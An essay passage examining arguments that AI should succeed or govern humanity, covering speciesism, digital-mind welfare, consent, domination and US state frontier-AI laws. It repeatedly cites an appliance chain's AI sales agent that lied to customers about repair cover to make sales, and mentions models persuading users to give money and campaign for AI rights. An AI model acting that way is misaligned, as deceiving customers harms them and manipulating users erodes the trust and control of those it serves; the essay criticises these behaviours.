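If species doesn't matter in itself, presumably it doesn't matter whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any morally relevant respect, and that people would owe those systems similar consideration. They add that people would probably owe these systems something extra for having created them, much as parents have duties to their children that they don't have to strangers.

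This claim is about what people would owe a machine that had interests, and it leaves open whether any existing machine has them.

It also gives no support to the idea that the best minds should win. According to a passage reproduced on the website End of Speciesism, higher intelligence doesn't entitle one human to use another, so it can't entitle humans to exploit animals. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent machine wouldn't be entitled to exploit people. Page used the word, which describes a prejudice against weaker creatures, to defend stronger ones.

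### Better lives in place of ours

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes much further than Singer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can make the world significantly better for future generations at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. In the fairly near future, people will plausibly be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose.
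3. Those beings could have better lives than humans.
4. People should therefore engineer their own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to the artificial beings.

This needn't involve killing anyone, since people could stop having children. Parents already make smaller choices of this kind. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* cites Julian Savulescu's 2001 paper on "procreative beneficence", the idea that couples should select the child likely to have the best life out of those they could have. It also cites Elizabeth Barnes, who denies that disability is in any way suboptimal. If she is right, kinds of lives are harder to rank than the third step suggests.

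The second step looks optimistic. The vending-machine simulations showed that developers can't yet give a model a trait as basic as honesty and be sure it will last.

A deeper problem with the first step is that the sacrifice is unlikely to be small. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that people rely on humanity's survival more than they realise. Someone who knew that the last human would die a few decades after her might see little point in cancer research or in writing a novel, even if she expected to live out her life in comfort. People who wanted children would lose far more. Shiller needs the last generations to accept these losses for the sake of beings who would not exist to miss anything if nobody created them.

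A *total utilitarian*, who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare, would reply that it is good to create happy beings as well as to make existing ones happy. But the total view has an ugly implication, which richard_ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, takes from the philosopher Simon Knutsson. If someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be slightly greater, traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to do so. A utilitarian can answer that no real killer could be sure of the result. That is true, but it means that whether killing eight billion people is wrong depends on a forecast of what would follow.

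The replacements might be much happier than us. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could get far more benefit than humans from each unit of resources, and could be far more numerous. They think digital minds could be real examples of the "utility monster" Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, a being that enjoys everything so much that utilitarians would have to give it whatever it could use.

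They also think people who aren't utilitarians should worry. Suppose a country guarantees every citizen a basic income. If a digital mind became a citizen and copied itself a million times overnight, the country would owe a million more incomes. That would leave much less for the humans, even though nobody had violated anyone's rights.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. If the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that 0.01% would equal everything people have today. The arrangement would still be extreme relative disempowerment, and people would have to trust the owners of the other 99.99% to leave their share alone.

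### A worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that they would be glad to let it take over. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025, attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked why people should insist on being the torch if AI could carry the flame further and have kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine.

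Faggella writes that a worthy successor must meet two main conditions. It must be conscious, and it must have *autopoiesis*, by which he means the ability to keep developing new powers and forms of experience. These conditions rule out many of the machines that might replace people, such as one that feels nothing or one that pursues the same narrow goal forever.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who is more sceptical than Faggella, proposes similar tests. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, existed as distinct individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. Even an AI built only to make paperclips would have a reason to learn some physics, but it might not care about music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. Alexander warns that an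 AI could lack all these traits if developers optimise it ruthlessly for a single goal. The appliance chain optimised its sales agent only for profit.

Vox objects that value is always value *to* someone, so there is no cosmic viewpoint from which a more valuable species could deserve to take our place. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the universe itself wants more intelligence, but it works less well against Faggella, because a conscious successor would also be someone to whom its future mattered.

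Not everybody at the symposium insisted that AI be conscious. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because developers had trained AI on human text and the human spirit would live on in that sense. The same reasoning would apply to a library, which would also preserve the text.

### Whether caution about AI is speciesist

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize accuses people who want to delay AI for safety of this prejudice. As he describes their usual case, a catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy the value of an immensely long future, so reducing the risk even slightly is worth more than getting the benefits of AI a few years sooner. Delay would give researchers time to reduce the risk, so they conclude that delay is right.

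Barnett thinks this reasoning works for an asteroid that kills all complex life but doesn't work in the same way for AI, because AI systems could run a civilisation of their own after humans had lost control or died out. A strict utilitarian would judge that civilisation by how much welfare it contained, regardless of which species enjoyed it. He concludes that the usual case depends on a preference for the human species, which its supporters rarely admit to. He suggests testing their arguments by replacing "human values" with "North American values" and seeing whether they still sound fair.

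He concedes that it would be a moral disaster for everyone now alive to die, even if equally valuable AIs replaced them. He also accepts that there could be a utilitarian case for delay, for example if AI systems turned out not to be conscious. But he complains that people seldom defend such premises, and says nobody should assume without evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one.

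But a utilitarian could favour delay without assuming that. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200. Handing over control today has an expected value of 100, the same as keeping it for good. Suppose also that ten years of research would show which kind of AI future to expect. People could then hand over control if the AI future would be worth 200 and keep it if it would be worth 0, so the expected value would be 150. Waiting would be the best choice if the delay reduced that value by less than 50.

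This argument gives no special weight to humans. It relies on extinction being permanent and on the hope that research would teach us something. Barnett could reply that the research might never settle the question, and that people would die in the meantime for lack of cures that AI could have found. That would be a disagreement about whether waiting does more good than harm, and a person could take either side without being prejudiced.

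### Why profit doesn't give a machine moral standing

None of these writers thinks that a machine deserves moral consideration because it earns money. Singer's principle applies to beings with interests. Shiller cares about how well lives go, and Faggella about consciousness and growth. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) mention sentience and sapience as possible grounds for moral status, and allow for others. Tegmark's worst case, according to an interview in IEEE Spectrum, is a universe in which highly intelligent machines have replaced humanity and none of them is conscious. He would call that universe a waste of space even if the machines ran an enormous economy.

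Someone who wanted to defend the appliance chain's agent by calling its critics speciesist would therefore have to establish several things:

- The agent has experiences, or some other trait that gives it interests of its own.
- Its life goes better because it took over the clerks' work.
- This benefit outweighs what the clerks and the misled customers lose, when everyone's interests count equally.
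- Nobody could give the agent the same benefit at a lower cost to people.

The chain's $100m gain isn't evidence for any of them. The money goes to the chain's human owners, not to the agent, so a manager who accused the clerks of speciesism would be asking them to make a sacrifice for other people's dividends.

Having moral standing wouldn't excuse the agent's lies either. A human salesman has the same moral status as his customers, and he still wrongs them when he sells them cover that doesn't exist. An indifferent agent is further from Singer's ideal than a speciesist is, because a speciesist gives full weight to the interests of his own kind and the agent gives no weight to anyone's.

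A successionist might reply that the first condition is unfair because we can't tell whether a machine has experiences. It is hard to tell, partly because developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so a model can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Developers can also train a model to deny having feelings, so a denial is equally hard to interpret. Many philosophers think the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, while others think consciousness requires a living body. People face similar uncertainty about animals, but animals, unlike language models, have nerves and an evolutionary history similar to ours.

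Even when the stakes are high, a small chance that AI systems are conscious doesn't settle whether their interests should come before ours, because anyone who can't tell whether a system feels anything can hardly be sure that it would enjoy what it felt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a population of AI systems is conscious, and that if it is, it will get 1,000 times as much welfare as people would from the same resources. Its expected welfare would then be ten times theirs. But if equally intense suffering were just as likely as enjoyment, the expected gain would be zero.

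Uncertainty about whether AI systems feel anything is a better argument for small precautions, such as letting a model end an abusive conversation, than for giving machines control of the economy. People lose very little from such a precaution if the model feels nothing, but they might never get back control of the economy if they gave it to machines that turned out to feel nothing.

### Which side to be on

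The defence of human priority so far has started from the premise that equal interests count equally. Other philosophers reject that premise and hold that people may favour humans even over a machine with equal or greater interests.

Bernard Williams defended putting human interests first in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which anything mattered, so people who favour humans needn't be claiming that humans have cosmic importance. Humans are important to us, and he considered that a respectable reason to care about them. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand humans very well and conclude that the world would be better without them. A utilitarian who agreed with their calculations would presumably have to help them. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left at that point.

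One objection is that racists and nationalists ask this question too. Williams expected this and pointed out that racists seldom give a person's colour as their whole reason for treating him badly. They claim that people of his race are stupid or dangerous, which is false, but suggests that even racists feel they need a better reason than colour. By contrast, people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone, without needing a theory about her abilities.

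This works against a racist who relies on false claims, but not against one who says he has nothing against other races and simply prefers his own. Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who opposes successionism, defends a preference for one's own kind that doesn't depend on humans being better than AI. Her position is honest, and it doesn't fail when a machine passes some new test of ability. But if a preference needs no justification, it's unclear what she could say to an engineer who prefers AI. Someone who wanted his own ethnic group to inherit the future could also use the same defence.

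One way to tell acceptable partiality from unacceptable partiality is whether it takes from others what is theirs. Nearly everyone accepts that a father may spend his money on shoes for his own daughter even when other children need shoes more, but that he may not steal another child's shoes to give to her. Segregation was the unacceptable kind because it took away other people's votes, schools and safety.

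Alexander uses a similar distinction. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He thinks humans would be right to fight back, even if the aliens were conscious and more advanced. Likewise, he says, nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He argues that the basic rights to life, liberty and property take priority over which side is more advanced.

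This is the best reply to the comparison with race, because it gives weaker groups the same protection whoever they are. But Alexander's rights protect people from force, and AI could displace people without force. The chain broke no property law when it dismissed its clerks, and a family that sells its land to a data centre has agreed to the sale. If people lost control of the economy through a long series of such bargains, a theory that covered only killing and theft would give no grounds for objecting.

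G. A. Cohen's defence of conservatism fills part of this gap. In an essay published in 2011, Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep the valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something a bit better. Someone who would swap every painting, college or friend for a slightly better one values only their quality, not the things themselves. On this view, human beings and their way of life are worth keeping as the particular things they are, and replacing us with Shiller's better creatures would make sense only if they were much better.

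Cohen's argument doesn't help people who defend unjust institutions as old and valued, because Cohen, a socialist, thought injustice had no value worth conserving. So his argument can't defend a racial hierarchy, or human control over conscious machines if that control is unjust. It also doesn't favour humans as such. If valuable AI minds come to exist, there will be a reason to keep them too.

The most recent and most political of these defences, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), warns that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for the sake of an enormous number of blissful AIs. It proposes an alternative theory called *Eigenism*, which weights each person's concern for another by how closely connected they are. On this view, a parent cares more about her child than about a stranger, and people care more about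 one another than about AI.

Giving AI welfare less weight than human welfare may not be enough to protect people. Suppose an AI counts a thousandth as much as a human, and 8 billion humans would each lose 100 units of welfare if AI took their place, a total loss of 800 billion units. If each AI gained 100 units, which would count as 0.1, then 8 trillion AIs would balance the loss, and a larger number would outweigh it. Such numbers are conceivable because software is easy to copy. To rule out replacement, an Eigenist would have to set the weight of AI welfare close to zero, which looks more like prejudice, or add a rule that no sum of benefits can justify destroying people, and that rule would then protect people more than the weights do.

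If connectedness justifies putting human interests first, it could also justify a white supremacist favoring his own race, because he feels closer to it, or the chain's managers favoring their shareholders, to whom they are more closely connected than to a shopper they'll never meet. *Suicidal Compassion* adds that people can still have empathy for strangers, but the customers and managers would disagree about how much people owe strangers.

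Its warning about the companies is weaker than its philosophical case. The warning relies partly on marriages and shared houses among people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation, and the paper concedes that none of the people it names may endorse extinction. Its suggestion that the government should block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies also seems excessive, since Singer is a utilitarian, and so were many early campaigners for prison reform and votes for women.

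Partiality toward humans is easiest to defend as a reason to refuse. People may decline to build their own replacements, and may keep what they need for decent lives, without treating anyone unjustly. Partiality would be much harder to defend if billions of conscious machines already existed and worked without pay or rights for human owners. Appeals to "our side" would then sound like those of any other ruling caste. If Schwitzgebel and Garza are right that creators owe extra duties to what they create, a company that expects to put people first would do well not to make conscious machines.

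### Why the view appeals to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI have heard the argument that it could end in disaster, but they are still working to make it more powerful. Most of them also want to think of themselves as good. It is also sad to imagine machines making human talents pointless. Successionism relieves these tensions by letting a builder believe that the future will be good, that he is on the right side of history, and that his work makes him a hero.

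Kulveit thinks the idea that putting human interests first is a prejudice gets much of its appeal from earlier movements. People who grew up admiring civil-rights campaigners don't want to be bigots, so they find "don't be speciesist" compelling. He also attributes the idea's appeal to the notion that AI systems are humanity's children and the belief that history moves in one direction.

This is a plausible account of why people come to believe in successionism, but it can't show that successionism is false. Kulveit says so himself and puts his counter-arguments in an appendix. One reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about the fear of AI. People's attachment to humanity has causes too, since evolution favoured creatures that looked after their own kind. If a convenient cause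 were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit that attachment as well as successionism.

Kulveit makes a better argument in the appendix, which is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had established the bolder claim that the kind companies are likely to produce is good. Faggella's conditions show how far apart these claims are. Someone could accept everything he says about the flame of consciousness and still oppose the systems that firms are building, because nobody has shown that those systems carry it. Kulveit also warns against confusing skill at persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some versions of GPT-4o persuaded users to give them money and campaign for AI rights, but this is not evidence that the model was right.

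It is unclear how many people in the industry hold this view. AI Frontiers quotes Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, but this is one researcher's impression of his colleagues.

### Who would count as human

Anyone who defends humanity also has to specify what they are defending. The philosopher Émile Torres raises this problem in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (6 October 2026). Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" obscures a second group of people, who reject the idea of separate AI successors but want humans to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, and to live on as "posthumans". In Torres's view, both groups expect our biological species to disappear and disagree only about what should replace it.

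Torres distinguishes between creating posthumans and letting them replace everyone else. Some people support creating posthumans and hope that ordinary humans could live alongside them. Torres finds this totally implausible, because posthumans would run everything and ordinary humans would use up resources and contribute nothing.

The objection to the label is fair. Someone who read only about AI successors could miss that a person can fiercely oppose them and still want no biological humans in the long run. Torres's examples are less convincing. They include Sam Altman, who has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits. Neither statement calls for anyone to die out. Torres alone infers that ordinary humans would soon vanish. That inference has the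 same weakness as other arguments from uselessness, since people do look after relatives who produce nothing. The first posthumans would presumably have parents and friends who were still ordinary humans, though those ties would be much weaker after several generations.

It's also hard to say where humanity would end. Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) argues against Shiller that people have been making themselves more artificial ever since they invented language and writing. That is a good reason not to treat every change as a betrayal of the species. But adopting writing didn't require people to die out, so it's a poor comparison for what Shiller proposes.

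Alexander doubts that merging would help people keep up with AI. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and he thinks that joining a brain to an AI would require so much rewiring that it might no longer be the same person's brain. His evidence comes from chess, where for about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone. Then the programs improved until the grandmaster no longer added anything.

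If the same thing happened in other work, merging wouldn't save anyone's job for long. A digital copy of Rosa might remember every customer she had calmed down, and on some theories of personal identity it would be Rosa. But if the sales agent handled complaints more cheaply, the appliance chain would have no more reason to employ the copy than it had for keeping her.

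## Whether the people affected have agreed

Nobody asked Rosa whether she wanted to stop working. If the chain had offered her full pay to leave and she had accepted, she would have the same income and free time as she does now, but much less to complain about. Similarly, a mugging victim with a broken nose has a reason to call the police, but a boxer with the same injury does not, because he agreed to fight.

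People's agreement to a system's effects can change whether the system counts as a safety failure, even if its behavior stays the same. Korinek and Balwit's definition of an externality covers effects on people who haven't agreed to them. But agreement excuses a loss only if the person knew what she was agreeing to and could have refused without ruining herself.

### What the customers and clerks agreed to

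A customer consents by buying, and most of the chain's customers got what they agreed to. The misled ones agreed to pay $90 for a repair plan that covered the pump, and got one that didn't. A line in the terms of sale warning that the AI may make mistakes wouldn't help the chain, because its managers knew about the false claims and kept the reward that encouraged them.

It is less clear whether the clerks have agreed. If they signed contracts that let the chain dismiss them with notice, they accepted some risk of losing their jobs. But someone who needs a wage can hardly refuse such a clause when most employers insist on it. The risk has also changed since they signed. A clerk hired in 2015 could expect that another shop might take her on if the chain let her go in a bad year. She had no reason to expect every shop to stop hiring clerks.

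Companies that need fewer staff often invite volunteers to leave in return for a payment. If the chain meant to go on paying each clerk $50,000 a year, it could have let each of them choose whether to stay or go. Suppose 800 left and 400 stayed. The 400 would earn $20m a year in wages, the same amount the chain would have paid them to sit at home, so offering the choice would have cost it almost nothing. The chain would also have learned how many clerks valued the work itself. If it planned to stop paying after a few years, though, it had a reason not to ask.

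Free individual choices can produce a result nobody chose, as when students stay on TikTok because their friends do. If most clerks everywhere took the money, those who wanted to go on working might find the occupation gone. Only a collective decision could deal with that. A vote is a weaker form of agreement than personal consent because it binds the people who lose it, but it is the best available for a change nobody can opt out of. No legislature considered the chain's agent or voted on it, so there has been no collective decision, even though the chain's managers might say that voters who let shops automate have tacitly accepted the consequences.

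The managers could also claim that people *would* agree if they were well informed. This is false of the misled customers, since the agent lied to make sales it would have lost by telling the truth. It is partly true of the clerks, because those who hated the job would probably take full pay to leave it, while others wouldn't.

### The case for a handover

The same question arises on a much larger scale if people decide whether AI should run their governments. Alexander (2026) defends a qualified yes in *Against Against Handover*. He rejects successionism, which would put AI in charge even at people's expense, and complains that critics confuse it with handoverism. Handoverists put human interests first and think that aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best.

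His argument depends on what he thinks a state is for. If it exists to provide services, such as public order and redistribution, he sees no more reason to insist on human legislators than on human refuse collectors. He sketches several versions of a handover, which differ greatly in how much they allow for people's agreement.

In the mildest version, machines replace human soldiers and nothing else changes. If the machines obey the president, he can stage a coup whenever he likes. Alexander would rather have machines that are loyal to democracy itself and would refuse to carry one out, as human soldiers might. He admits that this is harder to reverse than relying on people. Voters could approve such an army, but it is hard to see how they would disband it if it concluded that doing so would endanger democracy.

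In another version, an AI stands for president. Voters might choose it because it is cleverer than the other candidates, it never lies and its only goal is to serve them. This is close to ordinary democratic consent if people can vote it out four years later.

Alexander also imagines giving each citizen an AI delegate, trained on her political views, which votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. He says interest groups in California propose ballot measures with noble titles and hide billions of dollars for themselves at the bottom of the text, which a delegate would read in full. The citizen can overrule her delegate on any issue, so she agrees personally and can withdraw her agreement. But if she leaves every vote to it for ten years, she may no longer know enough to overrule it.

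In his most extreme version, once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". They would agree to this once, and their grandchildren would have to live with the result without having agreed to it.

The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, replies that people in such a world would be comfortable but would no longer decide their civilisation's direction. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or what role the consent of most of humanity would play. She quotes someone at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option and feared extinction more. Being resigned to an outcome because one sees no alternative is different from agreeing to it.

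Teslo's objection is very strong against the godlike AI but weaker against the delegates, because a citizen who can overrule her delegate still has a say.

*AI 2040*, a more detailed plan published in July 2026 by the AI forecasters at AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. According to ITmedia's Japanese summary, *Avoiding AI-Driven Ruin Requires a US–China Agreement*, AI would do about 85% of the work by 2035, and the US government would pay each citizen a dividend of about $1 million a year. From 2040, control of infrastructure and the armed forces would pass to AI if researchers had confirmed that it was safe.

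The delay would give people time to consider the handover, and the plan is partly meant to stop a handful of company bosses from deciding for everyone. But most of the agreement it calls for is between governments, some of them unelected. By 2040, many citizens would also have been living on a dividend for years and, without jobs, could not strike if they disliked the terms.

None of these proposals is a case for an indifferent AI. Alexander's presidential candidate wants only to serve people, and the AI Futures Project wants reliable ways to train honest and altruistic systems before anyone gives them power. An indifferent system in the same position would look after people only while it benefited from doing so. No handoverist would want the appliance chain's agent in charge of an army, because it lied to customers about a repair plan.

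### Who could say yes for everyone

By November, the heads of the AI companies were arguing about this in public. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give superintelligent systems some decision-making power. She also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to leave decisions to AI when lives depend on them, though he also said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

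Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished AI governing from AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. His view on tasks is mixed, and he thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adjust.

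A taxi passenger lets someone else drive but still chooses the destination. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, compares a handover to AI to riding in a very nice car with no control over where it is headed. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views and not his employer's, points out that this outcome can come about without anyone choosing it. If every company hands its management to AI to keep up with its rivals, people will have agreed to every step without agreeing to the result.

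*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build machines that replace human labour. Companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave. Anthropic, working with a non-profit, asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it trains Claude on. But the companies decide whether to consult the public and what to do with the answers. The essay does not object to individuals handing particular decisions to machines, only to a small group making that choice permanently for everyone else.

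A company could answer that nobody voted on the steam engine or the internet either. Democracies usually let people invent things and regulate them afterwards. That works as long as voters still have the power to regulate, and they might not have it after a handover.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the companies that reject a handover have anything better to offer. He thinks every other plan he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, people have to give or refuse their consent before anyone builds it, and a promise to consult them later would be worth very little.

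### What people would want if they knew more

Some defenders of a handover rely less on actual votes. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that future AI could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to make decisions that can't wait for a human committee. Before a handover, people should have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, is good at philosophy and has coherent preferences. The AI should also remain willing to change its values in response to good arguments and have handled lower-stakes jobs well, such as running a company.

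The last condition is a problem for profit-seeking systems. An agent that cheats people while running a shop has failed the test that was supposed to qualify it for bigger decisions. Bentham's Bulldog does not want such systems in power and fears, among other outcomes, that amoral profit-maximising AIs will take most of the world's resources.

The post takes the worry about disenfranchisement seriously and offers three replies. First, most future minds may be digital, so keeping all power in human hands could disenfranchise far more minds than a handover to AI would. Second, people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of space. Third, voting may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. For example, we don't ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments scientists develop.

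The cancer example leaves out consent. Patients don't design treatments, but they may refuse them, even when the doctor knows far more than they do and the refusal is a mistake. The doctor's expertise is a reason to listen to her, but she still needs the patient's permission to operate.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues in the post that people have a reason to bring about whatever their wiser selves would care about. Similarly, if you are about to drink from a glass without knowing it is poisoned, you have a reason to put it down, because you would if you knew. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a morally reflective AI could work out what people's wiser selves would care about.

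This shows that you would be wise to put the glass down, but it doesn't settle whether somebody else may take it from you. In an emergency they may, just as a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would surely want to live. But the surgeon is guessing because she can't ask, and the patient can complain when he wakes up. When there is time to ask people what they want, guessing is a poor substitute. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point in the 1970s about imaginary contracts, which he thought were not binding because nobody had made them. People might also decide, after full reflection, that they would rather govern themselves, even if they did it a little badly.

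### A kind keeper

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, gives a reason to object to a handover even if the AI never mistreats anyone. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power over her. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master permits it, and he has to keep the master's favor. In Pettit's terms, one party *dominates* a person if it can interfere in her choices at will, without having to take account of her interests or opinions, even if it never interferes.

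Rosa is in this position if her income depends on the managers' continued goodwill. She can fish all week, but she might hesitate to criticise the chain in a newspaper. She would be freer if the same money came from an independent trust that she could take to court. On this theory, the source of an income matters as well as its size.

Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. People in that position could have excellent lives, but they would have no say in whether those lives stayed that way.

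A handoverist might reply that a fully aligned AI isn't like a master, because it could never stop caring about people. That would require its values to be fixed permanently, but Bentham's Bulldog wants an AI whose values can change. An AI that can be argued out of its present morality could in principle be argued out of looking after us. If developers fixed its values, people would be stuck with any mistakes the developers had made.

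Alexander's more practical reply is that people already depend on institutions they don't control. An ordinary citizen can't stop the army from seizing power. She relies on soldiers who believe in democracy, so in his view societies have already entrusted their governments to other people.

Pettit would answer that people can depend on a power without being at its mercy. A tax office can take a person's money without dominating her if the law limits what it takes, a court will hear her appeal and voters can change the law. An army also depends on the society it guards for food, pay and recruits. A coup needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, whereas a million copies of one AI might all make the same decision at once.

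One voter's influence on any of these institutions is tiny, so citizens are less free by Pettit's standard than they think. Alexander is also right that if machines replace soldiers and workers anyway, a president whom the machines obey would dominate everyone, and a decent AI that refused his orders might leave people freer. The argument from domination therefore supports arrangements that the people living under them can reverse, whether the ruler is a human or an AI. By that standard an elected AI with a fixed term is better than a human dictator, and both the elected AI and a delegate that its owner can overrule are better than a godlike AI with one open-ended instruction.

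### What people tell pollsters

Polls can show whether a claim that people would agree is plausible, though they can't give consent on anyone's behalf. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who would refuse outright and people who would agree on conditions, so it doesn't show how many would accept a safe system that ran their country.

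In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, 63% of American adults supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. People often agree with a proposal when an interviewer puts it to them, and most respondents had probably never considered the downsides of such a ban.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts over the following weeks. Sixty-four per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. Similar shares of both groups, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

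Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse net view of AI than of ICE, the controversial immigration enforcement agency. The poll measures general dislike, and voters can dislike a technology but still use it every day.

Pollsters have rarely offered people the clerks' bargain of full pay without work. Gallup came fairly close in 2017, when it asked 3,297 American adults whether they supported a universal basic income to help people who lose their jobs to AI. 48% were in favour and 52% against, but someone could oppose a government programme and still take the money. The General Social Survey, an American study, has for decades asked people in work whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked. Roughly seven in ten usually say they would. Some of them would surely change their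 minds once they had the money, but the answers make it hard to assume that most clerks would choose to leave.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly measure what they expect to happen, not what they think people should accept. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 78% of the 111 AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Neither result shows whether the respondents favour a handover, oppose one, or have thought about it at all.

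The only figure for support among safety researchers comes from Teslo, who estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of handoverism, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. She puts the share higher among people in core roles at those companies. Her estimate is a personal impression from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, and it counts both people who would welcome a handover and people who merely expect one. Ball thinks they share the expectation, and that many of them would sincerely prefer something else if they could imagine it lasting.

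## What the law counts as a failure and who must answer

A customer who paid for repair cover that doesn't exist can sue the appliance chain without anyone first deciding whether its agent was "safe". Most of the laws that would help her predate AI. Laws passed in the name of AI safety deal mainly with mass deaths and losses in the billions, and they place most of their duties on the companies that build the most powerful models, so they barely apply to the chain.

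### Fifty people or a billion dollars

*California SB 53* (2025), which the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces, was the first US state law of this kind. It requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm also has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

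- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, Illinois became the third state with such a law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as following one template. The laws differ mostly in reporting and penalties. The New York entries below come from the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial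 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Time to report a critical incident | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | January 2027, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |

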